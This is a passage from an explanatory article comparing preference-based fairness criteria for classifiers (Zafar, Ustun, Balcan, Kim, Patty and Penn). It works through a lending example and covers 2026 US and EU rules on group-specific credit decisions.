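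A problem of this kind is called a convex-concave program. *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016) provides software for solving it approximately. Starting from some initial weights, the software replaces the convex function that makes the problem hard with a straight-line approximation that touches it at those weights. It solves the resulting convex problem to get new weights, then repeats the process from there. Since the straight line never lies above the convex function, weights that make the line large enough make the function large enough too. The software tolerates violations at first and penalizes them more heavily in later rounds. The method finds a solution that is good compared with its neighbors but may not be the best overall, and the solution depends on the starting point. The usual remedy, which Zafar (2019) discusses in his doctoral thesis,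 *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*, is to try several random starting points and keep the best result.

The sum that replaces the count is also imperfect. A person with a score of 10 contributes as much to it as ten people with a score of 1. Doubling all the weights doubles the sum without changing any decision, although the training objective penalizes large weights. A conference reviewer asked Zafar and colleagues to show that a good solution to the approximate problem is also good for the original one. The thesis still describes the constraints as "merely proxies". Anyone using the method therefore needs to check the actual approval rates afterwards.

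### Results on synthetic data

Zafar and colleagues tested the method in 2017, mostly on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They trained each model on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, then averaged the results over five random splits. They measured each group's benefit as the share of its members who got the favorable decision.

The first dataset had 20,000 artificial points with two features. Half the points belonged to the favorable class, and most of those were in group 1. The thesis gives the following results, with each group's benefit under the other group's rule in brackets. A group envies the other if its number in brackets is larger.

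| Classifier | Accuracy | Benefit, group 0 | Benefit, group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate rules, no fairness constraint | 0.87 | 0.16 (0.20) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| Treatment and impact parity | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | 0.20 (0.17) | 0.84 (0.83) |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | 0.58 (0.21) | 0.86 (0.96) |
| Both preference criteria | 0.73 | 0.58 (0.43) | 0.97 (0.96) |

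Parity reduced the classifier's accuracy to nearly that of a coin flip. Preferred treatment barely reduced accuracy, but it removed only a small amount of envy in group 0 and left a gap of 64 percentage points between the groups.

Preferred impact made a bigger difference, raising group 0's benefit from 0.16 to 0.58. As Zafar explains, the parity classifier equalized the groups by approving unqualified people in group 0 and refusing qualified people in group 1. The preferred-impact classifier made only the first kind of mistake. It approved well over half of each group, although only half of all the data points belonged to the favorable class. Accuracy understates the cost to a lender, which usually loses more on a default than on a missed loan.

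A second dataset had 4,000 points that no straight line could separate well. Zafar and colleagues used a support vector machine with a kernel, which can learn curved boundaries. Accuracy was 0.96 without constraints, 0.61 with parity, 0.93 with preferred treatment and 0.84 with preferred impact. This time the preferred-impact classifier also satisfied preferred treatment.

### Results on real data

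The three real datasets were the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, the Adult dataset for predicting income, and records of pedestrians stopped by New York police. On all three, using separate rules for each group without a fairness constraint left at least one group envious of another group's rule. Preferred treatment removed the envy with almost no loss of accuracy. Preferred impact reduced accuracy more but was still more accurate than parity.

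The stop-and-frisk task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon, and the favorable decision was a prediction of no weapon. In the 2012 records, 97% of stops found no weapon, so the thesis used a sample with equal numbers of people with and without one. Zafar and colleagues report these results in their conference slides:

| | No constraint | Parity | Both preference criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
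| Black pedestrians cleared (under the other group's rule) | 67% (34%) | 50% (50%) | 78% (76%) |
| White pedestrians cleared (under the other group's rule) | 12% (22%) | 52% (52%) | 52% (33%) |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Without a constraint, the classifier cleared far more Black than white pedestrians, according to the thesis because police found weapons on a larger share of the white people they stopped. Parity helped white pedestrians at the expense of Black ones. The preference criteria gave white pedestrians the same benefit as parity and Black pedestrians much more, while recovering about half of the lost accuracy. The gap between the groups was still 26 points. Since half the people in the sample had weapons, the classifier also tended to err by clearing people who were carrying one.

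On COMPAS, where the favorable decision was a prediction that a defendant would not reoffend within two years, the parity classifier was barely more accurate than random guessing. Zafar and colleagues found that the preferred-treatment classifier was about as accurate as the unconstrained one but gave at least one group fewer favorable decisions than parity would have. The preferred-impact classifier gave every group at least as many as parity would have, but one group would have received more under another group's classifier. Imposing both criteria fixed this and lowered accuracy slightly further.

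On Adult, all the classifiers were between about 81% and 85% accurate, so the new criteria could improve accuracy only a little. Imposing both criteria gave slightly lower accuracy than imposing parity. The parity classifier did not use group membership and it equalized benefits, so it already satisfied both criteria. The lower accuracy therefore came from the training method, which failed to find a solution at least as good as the parity classifier. Zafar suspects that splitting the data was partly responsible, since each group's classifier learned only from that group's records. The approximate constraints and the search from a single starting point to a nearby solution could also have contributed.

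The parity classifier in these comparisons could not use separate rules for the two groups. As in the example with men and women, some of the preference criteria's gain in accuracy may have come from lifting that restriction. To measure how much, the experiments would have needed to include a classifier with separate rules and equal benefits.

All these results are from 2017 and concern linear and kernel models. The code that Zafar and colleagues released, *fair classification*, implements only logistic regression, and the thesis leaves neural networks and decision trees to future work.

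## Where group preference fails

Zafar and colleagues' preferred treatment criterion compares a group's rule with other groups' rules, and their preferred impact criterion compares a classifier with a parity classifier. A decision maker who controls the basis for comparison can meet either criterion without helping anyone much.

### One rule for everyone

When everyone faces the same rule, no group can prefer another group's rule, so preferred treatment holds automatically. In the example with 300 men and 300 women, the single classifier that approves every qualified woman and refuses every man therefore satisfies preferred treatment. It does not use sex as an input, so a qualified man would gain nothing by presenting himself as a woman.

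A lender can also disguise separate rules as one. Suppose it requires a credit score of 620 from group 0 and 680 from group 1. Group 1 would do better under group 0's rule, so the lender fails the test. But if 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 live in the same district, the lender can require 680 in that district and 620 everywhere else. This single rule does not use group membership, so the lender passes, although nearly everyone in group 1 still faces the higher cutoff.

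Openly separate rules can also satisfy group preference if the other group's rule is bad enough. The lender could keep the cutoff of 680 for group 1 and require 620 plus ten years as a customer from group 0. If hardly anyone in group 1 has been a customer that long, group 1 gets more loans under its own rule and does not prefer group 0's.

Zafar and colleagues present preferred treatment as a relaxation of treatment parity, so they intend it to allow rules that ignore group membership. They use preferred impact to address unequal outcomes, and they train some classifiers to satisfy both criteria. The rule that refuses every man fails this combined test because the parity rule in that example approves 22% of men. However, how much the test protects a group depends on how well the parity rule treats that group.

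### The choice of benchmark

A classifier that refuses everyone satisfies impact parity, because every group's benefit is zero. Any classifier offers preferred impact over it. If the benchmark instead approves everyone, only a classifier that also approves everyone offers preferred impact.

The benchmark in Zafar and colleagues' experiments was a parity classifier trained to be as accurate as possible. In the running example, this choice makes the verdict depend on the lender's costs. Suppose group benefit is the approval rate, and the lender can only adjust its yes-or-no decisions at random. It approves 56% of group 0 and 22% of group 1. To equalize the rates, it could make 34 more loans in group 1, about 27 of which would go to defaulters. Or it could withdraw 34 loans in group 0, about 29 of which would have gone to good borrowers. Which option is cheaper depends on how much a default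 costs compared with a missed good loan.

| Cost of a default, in missed good loans | Cheapest rule with equal approval rates | Does the original classifier offer preferred impact over it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Approve 56% of each group | No |
| 2 | Approve 22% of each group | Yes |
| 4.5 | Approve nobody | Yes, and so does any other classifier |

The first switch happens at a cost of about 1.1 and the second at about 3.3. In Hardt and colleagues' credit score study, a default cost the lender about four and a half times what a repaid loan earned. A lender with those costs and this classifier would have no obligations under preferred impact. If the lender measures benefit by the true positive rate instead, the original classifier passes with its whole 30-point gap, even when both errors cost the same.

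Zafar and colleagues argue that preferred impact keeps the gains that parity would have brought to a disadvantaged group. This is true if parity would have brought gains. On their synthetic data, parity raised group 0's approval rate from 16% to 51%, so guaranteeing that group at least its parity rate was worthwhile. When the lender reaches parity by cutting group 0's loans, group 1 has no gains to keep. A regulator could prevent this by setting the benchmark itself, but it would then have to decide how many loans each group should get, which is most of the original problem.

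### When approval is not a benefit

Zafar and colleagues also assume that a group prefers whichever rule approves more of its members. Group 1 would then most prefer a lender that approves all 100 of its applicants, 70 of whom would default. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, borrowers gain 75 credit score points for repaying and lose 150 for defaulting. With those figures, that lender would lower the group's average score by 82.5 points, whereas the original classifier, which approves only 22 people, would raise it by 0.75.

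The alternative definition counts approvals only among people with Y = 1. Loans to defaulters then no longer raise a rule's benefit, but they don't lower it either, so approving everyone still gives the highest possible benefit.

Some lenders harm borrowers by approving them for loans. Some target women with predatory products such as subprime loans, according to the National Consumer Law Center press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Counting approvals would make those women appear to be the favored group.

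### Large scores in place of approvals

The training method also has a loophole, because its constraints add up approved people's scores instead of counting approvals. A score is a person's distance from the decision boundary multiplied by the size of the weights, so scaling up the weights raises the sum without changing any decision. For preferred impact, the sum only has to reach a fixed number computed from the parity classifier. If that classifier approves 50 people with a score of 1 each, a classifier that approves only five can match it by giving each a score of 10. Any classifier that approves at least one person in each group can meet the constraints if its weights are large enough.

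Two parts of the training objective discourage inflating the scores. One is the loss, which in logistic regression is larger for more confident mistakes. A person whom the classifier wrongly approves adds 1.3 to the loss with a score of 1, and 10 with a score of 10. The other is the regularizer, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, which grows a hundredfold when the weights grow tenfold. The loss discourages inflation only if the classifier makes mistakes. When a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, larger weights reduce the loss, and only the regularizer limits them. In general, the algorithm will meet the constraint in whatever way increases the objective least, which may be partly by approving more people and partly by inflating the scores.

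Preferred treatment is harder to cheat, because both sides of its constraints contain weights. Doubling the weights in every group's rule doesn't change whether the constraints hold. But if only one group envies the other, the lender can still hide that envy by rescaling one group's rule. Suppose the scores of approved people in group 0 add up to 40 under their own rule and 50 under group 1's, so group 0 fails its constraint. Those in group 1 add up to 100 under their own rule and 60 under group 0's. Multiplying the weights in group 0's rule by 1.5 turns the 40 into 60 and the 60 into 90, so both groups now pass with the same decisions as before. This works whenever the product of the two groups' sums under their own rules (here 4,000) is at least the product of their sums under each other's (3,000).

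The results that Zafar and colleagues report are not affected, since they counted actual approvals on test data.

### Accuracy as the benefit

A later line of work keeps the idea of group preference but changes what groups want. It builds on *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017), which studied what people lose when groups have to share a classifier. Suppose one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in the majority and predicts the opposite of the outcome in the minority. A linear classifier has to give the feature the same weight for everyone, even if group membership is also an input, so it can't do better than a coin flip in both groups at once. Two "decoupled" classifiers, each trained on one group, classify everyone correctly.

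Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues prove that for two common types of model, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, there are datasets on which the best shared classifier makes at least 25 more mistakes per 100 people than the best separate ones. On such data, whichever shared classifier is used, at least one group could reduce its error rate by 25 percentage points or more with a different classifier of the same type.

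Their method trains several classifiers for each group, which approve different numbers of people, and then picks the combination with the lowest "joint loss". The designer writes this loss and so has to state how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups. They warn that if the designer puts more than half of the weight on the gap in error rates, the loss can fall when the better-off group's decisions get worse, which is another case of leveling down.

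Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, added preference guarantees to decoupled classifiers. Let R_z(h) be the error rate of classifier h on people in group z, including people it has not yet seen. If h_z is the group's own classifier and h_0 is a pooled one, trained on everyone without group membership, they require

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0), which they call rationality, and

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′), which they call envy-freeness,

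for every group z and every other group z′. Nobody who wants an accurate decision then has a reason to hide or misreport their group.

In one example, two groups of about 600 people have opposite patterns. Separate classifiers have an error rate of 33% in each group. A pooled classifier fits the slightly larger group's pattern, so its error rate is 33% for that group and 67% for the other. If the pooled classifier must be equally accurate for both groups, its error rate is 50% in each, so both would do better with separate classifiers.

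Using accuracy solves some of the earlier problems. A loan to someone who will default now counts as a mistake, and the benchmark is the most accurate pooled model, so the lender can't substitute a rule that refuses everyone. The first loophole remains because giving every group the pooled model satisfies both conditions with equality, even if that model refuses every man. The rest of Ustun and colleagues' method works against this by looking for separate models that do better.

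Accuracy is also a poor measure of what borrowers want. In the running example, the original classifier classifies 78 of the 100 people in group 1 correctly. Raising that group's true positive rate to 0.8 with the crude classifier lowers this number to 49. Refusing all 100 would be correct for 70 of them, so by this measure group 1 would prefer no loans to equality of opportunity. Ustun and colleagues intend their criteria for medicine, where patients generally benefit from a correct diagnosis, rather than for cases like this one. They consider parity appropriate for hiring and sentencing.

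### Splitting groups without harming them

Training a separate model for each group leaves less data for each model, so a small group can end up worse off with its own model than with the pooled one. The problem grows with the number of attributes. Two sexes and three age bands make six groups, and some of them may be tiny.

Ustun and colleagues therefore split the population step by step. They start with the pooled model and consider every attribute that could divide the population while leaving enough data in each part. For each possible split, they train new models and calculate an upper bound on the probability that some group would prefer a different model. They make the split with the lowest bound and repeat until no more splits are possible, recording every stage. The resulting tree might, for example, give one model to young men, one to old men and one to all women.

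Ustun and colleagues next test every stage of the tree on data held back from training. For each of the smallest groups, they use a statistical test to compare the group's assigned model with the pooled model and with every other model in the tree. They discard a tree if any test finds significant harm. From the remaining trees, they choose the one with the lowest error rate in its worst-off group.

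They also avoid inflated scores by minimizing the number of mistakes directly, using integer programming (a method for optimizing over whole-number choices). Each model then makes as few mistakes on its own training data as any linear classifier can. This method is slow in the worst case, but their models often took only minutes to train.

Doing well on training data doesn't guarantee that a group will prefer its model in practice. Ustun and colleagues prove that all the guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ if every group's own model beats its rivals on the training data by some margin ε_z and the group has at least

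n_z ≥ (64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2|Z|²/δ)) / ε_z²

people in that data, where |H| is the number of classifiers the algorithm can choose from and |Z| is the number of groups. With 12 groups, only 1,000 possible classifiers, a margin of five percentage points and δ = 5%, each group would need about 191,000 people. The largest dataset in their experiments had 62,916 in total. The theorem explains why simple models and large margins help, but in practice the method relies on the tests.

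Those tests assume that the tree does no harm unless the data show otherwise. A tree with nine models and 12 groups needs 108 tests, so the threshold for each has to be strict to keep false alarms rare. At the overall significance level of 10% that Ustun and colleagues used, the two models being compared would have to disagree about at least 11 people in a group, with the group's own model wrong every time, before the test could detect harm. In a small group, the models may never disagree about that many people. Ustun and colleagues call their approach optimistic and mention the alternative of splitting only when there is evidence that it helps.

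They compared their method with Zafar and colleagues' on five datasets. A violation here means that a group would get significantly more accurate decisions from the pooled model or another group's model.

| Dataset | Groups | Violations, Zafar and colleagues | Violations, Ustun and colleagues | Largest gain in accuracy for any group | Change in the accuracy gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
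| Income (Adult) | 12 | 3 | 0 | 10.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 points | −6.8 points |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Violent crime (COMPAS) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 14.4 points | −8.4 points |

The last two columns compare Ustun and colleagues' models with the pooled model. On two datasets the gap between groups widened, which their criteria permit as long as no group ends up worse off.

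The comparison is a little unfair to Zafar and colleagues, whose published constraints protect approvals, not accuracy. Still, on the income data their method produced violations even on its training data, which Ustun and colleagues attribute to small groups, outliers and the approximate objective. Much of the improvement seems to come from counting mistakes directly. The same tree procedure with ordinary logistic regression had five violations across the five datasets when Ustun and colleagues tested it, as many as training a separate logistic regression for each group without safeguards.

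### Groups that the algorithm chooses

All these methods require each person's group label. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop that requirement. They train a small neural network to sort people into groups by their other features, while training a separate classifier for each group. The objective rewards groupings in which each group's own classifier makes fewer mistakes on that group than the pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers. Because the network otherwise tends to put most people into one group, they add a penalty for unequal group sizes.

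Their main measure is the share of people whom the assignment does not harm, meaning that their assigned classifier is right about them or every other classifier is wrong too. They compared two learned groups with two groups defined by a protected attribute:

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Not harmed, learned groups | Not harmed, attribute | Accuracy, learned groups | Accuracy, attribute | Accuracy, pooled |
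| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (race) | 90.7% | 91.6% | 83.4% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| German credit (sex) | 90.6% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 97.7% | 93.4% | 90.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Violent crime (race) | 91.7% | 91.1% | 81.9% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

(For violent crime, the paper elsewhere gives 96.3% and 83.2% for what appears to be the same setup with learned groups, so that row is less reliable.)

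The learned groups produced more accurate decisions on all four datasets, while splitting by the protected attribute was less accurate than not splitting. The no-harm figures are harder to interpret because the measure partly reflects how much the classifiers agree. If every group had the same classifier, nobody could do better with another one and the share would be 100%.

Cai and colleagues also report no violations of rationality or envy-freeness on three datasets where Ustun and colleagues' tree with logistic regression had a total of four violations. They leave out the version of the tree that minimizes mistakes directly, which also had no violations.

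More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only the groups the algorithm learns. On the rearrest data, one learned group contained more non-white men under 45 and the other more non-white women between 25 and 45, but neither matched any race or sex. Black defendants could be worse off overall than under the pooled model even if both learned groups were better off. Cai and colleagues prove that learned groups can do at least as well on their objective as groups based on a protected attribute if the network can reproduce the protected groups exactly from the other features, but a lender without group labels cannot check whether the network has reproduced them.

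### What American law allows

American credit law forbids most group-specific rules, whether or not the groups would prefer them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, allows a statistical credit score to use age if it does not count old age against anyone, but prohibits it from using any other protected characteristic as a variable. A cutoff that depends on race or sex makes the decision depend on that variable, so the ban appears to cover Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds as well as the separate classifiers in this section.

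One exception is the special purpose credit program, which lets lenders reserve credit for people who would otherwise not get it. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programs.

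The rule also removes much of the legal pressure to look for unequal results, because it rejects disparate-impact claims under the Act. Those claims challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately hurts one group without a good business reason. Under this reading, neutral criteria are unlawful only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to help or hurt people because of a protected characteristic. The decision rule that approves women and refuses all men would be legal if nobody intended that result, and it also satisfies preferred treatment. The proxy clause covers intentional advantages too, so it could apply to a lender that selects neutral features to raise one group's approval rate.

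The CFPB's rule narrowing disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, which notes that courts may not agree with the rule. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never decided whether ECOA allows them. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer describes the suit as a challenge to the changes to disparate impact, special credit programs and the discouragement of applicants. A successful suit would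 not make group thresholds legal in ordinary credit scoring.

Employment law is even more explicit, as the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Post-processing with group thresholds fits that description almost exactly, at least where a hiring classifier's score counts as such a test. In practice, though, police forces and other employers often set different cutoffs for men and women on physical tests so that similar shares of each pass.

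### Sensitive data in European law

In the European Union, data protection law restricts companies' use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

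The permission applies only when the processing is strictly necessary. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the job must be impossible to do effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. The digital rights group EDRi thinks the change goes too far. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards.

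A lender may therefore have a legal route to the data it needs to test whether its classifier refuses more good borrowers from one ethnic group, if nothing less intrusive would work. The legal basis for group thresholds is more doubtful, because the lender would need to know every applicant's ethnicity at the time of each decision, rather than only a sample's, and would have to show that it could not correct the bias during training instead. Even if the lender is allowed to process the data, treating two applicants differently because of their ethnicity may still be discrimination.

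## Individual preferences and their link to equal error rates

Preferred treatment and preferred impact are based on the number of approvals a whole group receives, so a group can prefer a rule that many of its members dislike. Suppose the lender's rule for group 1 approves 22 of the group's 100 applicants, while the rule for group 0 would approve 20 others. Group 1 as a whole prefers its own rule, but those 20 people would prefer group 0's. Zafar and colleagues leave individual preferences to future work.

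### Envy-free classification

Balcan, Dick and colleagues applied envy-freeness to individuals in *Envy-Free Classification* (2019). Let u(x, y) be the value, from 0 to 1, that person x places on outcome y, and let h(x) be the outcome that the classifier gives to x. This can be a lottery over several outcomes, which is worth its average value. The classifier is envy-free if

u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′))

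for every two people x and x′.

Their main example is credit card advertising. Bob may see an ad for a card with worse rates than the one Alice sees, and this is not unfair if Bob is more interested in his card. Showing everyone their favorite ad is always envy-free, because any number of people can see the same ad. But some ads earn the platform more than others, so it looks for the most profitable assignment that causes no envy.

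The criterion becomes trivial when everyone wants the same outcome. Every loan applicant prefers approval, so anyone with a lower chance of a loan envies anyone with a higher chance. The lender would have to give all 200 applicants the same chance, whatever it knew about them. Balcan and colleagues say that their criterion does not suit decisions about loans or reoffending.

Even with varied tastes, envy-freeness can require very little. In a version of one of their examples, a platform makes money from a user only by showing him an ad he finds worthless. He envies another user, who sees an ad he would value at 0.1. The platform can remove his envy by showing him his favorite ad, which he values at 1, one time in ten and the worthless ad the other nine. His average value is then 0.1, the same as he would get from the other user's ad.

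A platform can check for envy only among the users in its data, and a rule that causes no envy among them may still cause a lot among new users. Balcan and colleagues prove that without limits on the kind of rule, the sample the platform needs may grow exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, even 524,288 people may not be enough. No matter how the platform extends its decisions to new people, some possible preferences will almost certainly leave substantial envy in at least 4% of pairs.

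Their main theorem avoids this problem by limiting the platform to classifiers that pick at random among a fixed number of simple rules. If such a classifier causes little envy between randomly drawn pairs of people in a large enough sample, with high probability it causes little envy in the whole population. The required number of pairs grows almost linearly with the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexibly the family of rules can label people, and roughly with the square of the number of rules the classifier picks from.

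However, the guarantee only limits the share of pairs in which one person envies the other. If a minority made up 5% of the population and every member envied everyone outside it, less than 5% of pairs would involve envy. A platform that wants to protect a small group would need to test that group separately.

### Preference-informed fairness

Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, combine envy-freeness, which doesn't consider qualifications, with Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should receive similar treatment, which doesn't consider preferences. They imagine a university that assigns students to interviews with three employers. Three equally qualified students each have a different first choice. Similar treatment requires giving them similar lotteries over the employers, so the university can't give each student her first choice. Envy-freeness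 allows that, but if a fourth student with much lower grades shares one of the first choices and gets no interview, the assignment is no longer envy-free, because he envies the student who got the interview he wanted.

Kim and colleagues allow both decisions. For every two people i and j, they require some alternative outcome p for person i that meets two conditions:

- p is as close to j's outcome as the similarity between i and j demands.
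- i likes their actual outcome at least as much as p.

A student who gets her first choice passes because she prefers it to the interviews that the equally qualified students got. The fourth student's qualifications differ so much from the others' that the university may treat him differently, even if he is disappointed.

If students care only about their first choice, giving all three the same lottery satisfies one of them on average, whereas preference-informed fairness can satisfy all three. But it can also leave people worse off. Suppose a platform can show three ads to a population of equally qualified people, who all value only the first ad. The platform earns 0.51 per person from that ad. The second ad earns 1 from each person in one half of the population and nothing from the other half, and the third ad does the reverse. If the platform has to treat everyone alike, it shows the first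 ad, because either of the others would earn only 0.5 per person. Under preference-informed fairness, it can earn 1 per person by showing the second ad to one half and the third to the other. Nobody envies anyone else, because nobody sees the ad they all value. Kim and colleagues suggest preventing this with a floor on people's welfare, set at what they would get under some policy of similar treatment.

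The preference-based condition also has a version for demographic parity. Let S be a protected group and let h be the classifier's decisions. There must be an alternative set of decisions h′ that leaves the decisions for everyone outside S unchanged and gives S the same approval rate as everyone else. Every member of S must like their decision under h at least as much as under h′.

For example, suppose an employer assigns night shifts to everyone in group 0, all of whom want them, and to 80 of the 100 people in group 1. The other 20 don't want night shifts. This assignment violates demographic parity because the rates are 100% and 80%, but it satisfies the preference-informed version because those 20 people prefer it to the alternative of assigning night shifts to everyone.

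This test relies on knowing what people want. Kim and colleagues warn that a system may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately. An employer that wrongly believed women disliked night shifts could use that belief to justify giving them fewer of those shifts.

When everyone wants approval, the preference-informed version mostly reduces to parity. No member of S may prefer the alternative, so the group's approval rate must be at least as high as the rate outside it. The lender fails this condition for group 1 because it approves 22% of that group and 56% of those outside it. If both groups have this protection, their approval rates must be equal.

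### When envy-freeness implies equal error rates

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, prove a similar result for equalized odds, which they call error rate balance. As in their later work on stakes, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, and each has a private type, such as their cost of complying. The algorithm bases its decision on the person's group and a noisy signal of that choice. It is envy-free if nobody, given their type, would expect a higher payoff in the other group. This is less demanding than Balcan and colleagues' version, because people who comply have no reason to compare themselves with people who don't.

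Their theorem concerns problems with two behaviors and two possible decisions. If people's payoffs do not depend on their group, an algorithm is envy-free exactly when it satisfies equalized odds.

The core of the proof is easiest to see if a favorable decision is worth r and complying costs c. A person then expects a payoff of

- r × TPR − c from complying, or
- r × FPR from not complying,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates in their group. They choose whichever is larger. Someone in group 0 with cost c must not prefer group 1, and someone in group 1 with the same cost must not prefer group 0, so the two must expect the same payoff. This has to hold at every cost. People with a very high cost never comply, so their payoff is r × FPR in either group, and the false positive rates must be equal. People who like complying, and so have a negative cost, will comply in either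 group if they like it enough. Their payoffs match only if the true positive rates are equal too. Conversely, if both rates match, changing groups makes no difference to anyone.

The theorem fails if there are three possible decisions. Suppose everyone values a small loan half as much as a large one. A group that always gets small loans has no reason to envy a group that gets large loans half the time and refusals the other half, yet the two groups receive very different decisions.

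The link also fails if payoffs depend on group. If one group wants a medical treatment and the other does not, a hospital can treat only the first group without causing envy. The link also requires that people who would comply and people who would not both care which decision they get, and that each group include both kinds of people. One person's payoff must not depend on what others do, which is doubtful when people compete for a fixed number of jobs.

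In one of Patty and Penn's examples, an employer's hiring algorithm rejects everyone in one group. Training for the job takes effort and wouldn't get them hired, so nobody in that group trains, and every rejection is correct. In the other group, the algorithm hires according to a test that is right 80% of the time, so it makes mistakes only about the group it favors. Checking for envy still detects the discrimination, because even an untrained person from the rejected group would have a 20% chance of a job if they were in the favored group.

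### What it means to switch groups

Preferred treatment, by contrast, allows the lender to keep its 30-point gap in true positive rates. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a different kind of switch between groups. In Zafar and colleagues' test, members of a group keep their own features and face the other group's rule. In Patty and Penn's model, people keep their type but take on the new group's measurement noise, so the algorithm measures their behavior as accurately as it measures everyone else's in that group.

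For the running example, the table shows a good borrower's chance of getting a loan under the original classifier, which applies one rule to everyone, and under the equalized-odds fix, which randomly changes some decisions in each group.

| | Own group | Own file, other group's rule (Zafar and colleagues) | Other group's error rates (Patty and Penn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier, group 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
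| Original classifier, group 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Equalized-odds fix, group 0 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Equalized-odds fix, group 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Under the original classifier, good borrowers in group 1 would gain nothing from group 0's rule, but they would gain 30 points if the lender could recognize them as reliably as those in group 0. The original classifier therefore passes Zafar and colleagues' test and fails Patty and Penn's. The fix passes Patty and Penn's test because it equalizes the error rates, but it fails Zafar and colleagues' because good borrowers in group 0 would do much better under group 1's rule.

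Patty and Penn defend their version by arguing that people could otherwise gain by cheating, like a lawyer who becomes a doctor by taking the bar exam. They also say it would be interesting to study a version in which people keep their own measurement noise.

Which version is better depends on the applicant's complaint. If she suspects that the lender holds her group to a stricter standard, Zafar and colleagues' version is the relevant one, because it compares her result with the one she would get if she submitted the same file with a different group on it. If she thinks the lender knows too little about people like her, that comparison won't help, and Patty and Penn's is the relevant one. Their comparison fits Hardt and colleagues' argument that the lender should bear the cost of its own uncertainty.

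The theorem also needs a comparison for each type of person, because group averages can hide envy. Suppose 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would repay a loan, and the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.1 in group 0, and 0.7 and 0.2 in group 1. The lender approves 52% of group 0 and would approve 50% at group 1's error rates. It approves 35% of group 1 and would approve 31% at group 0's error rates. Each group as a whole prefers its own error rates, but people in group 1 who would repay and people in group 0 who would default prefer the other group's.

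### Envy after the decision

Patty and Penn also consider how people fare after a decision. In their model, people benefit when others believe they complied, and that belief depends on the decision and the person's group. An algorithm is "prejudice-free" if nobody who has received a decision would gain by belonging to the other group with the same decision. Patty and Penn prove that, in binary problems, this is equivalent to predictive parity if and only if people in both groups benefit equally from being thought to have complied. Their definition of predictive parity is slightly stricter than the usual one because it also requires unfavorable decisions to be equally informative about each group.

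In the running example, a smaller share of approved borrowers repay in group 1 than in group 0. A second lender that saw only a person's group and the first lender's decision would therefore have reason to offer approved borrowers in group 1 worse terms. It would also have reason to treat refused applicants in group 1 less favorably, since only 19% of them would have repaid, compared with 27% in group 0.

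The equalized-odds fix makes this problem worse because it lowers group 1's precision from 68% to 63% and leaves group 0's unchanged. Nobody would want to change groups before applying, in Patty and Penn's sense, but a borrower in group 1 would want to after being approved. An algorithm generally can't be both envy-free and prejudice-free when base rates differ, for the same reason that it can't satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

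### Swapping outcomes between groups

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah compare outcomes instead of rules in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (2020). They imagine each member of a group G receiving the outcome of a randomly chosen member of another group G′. G is free of envy if its members would not gain on average:

average of u(x, h(x′)) − u(x, h(x)) ≤ 0, for x in G and x′ in G′.

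The group envy-freeness test uses only the decisions people actually received, so an employer or lender can't pass it by giving the other group a rule that rejects people outside it.

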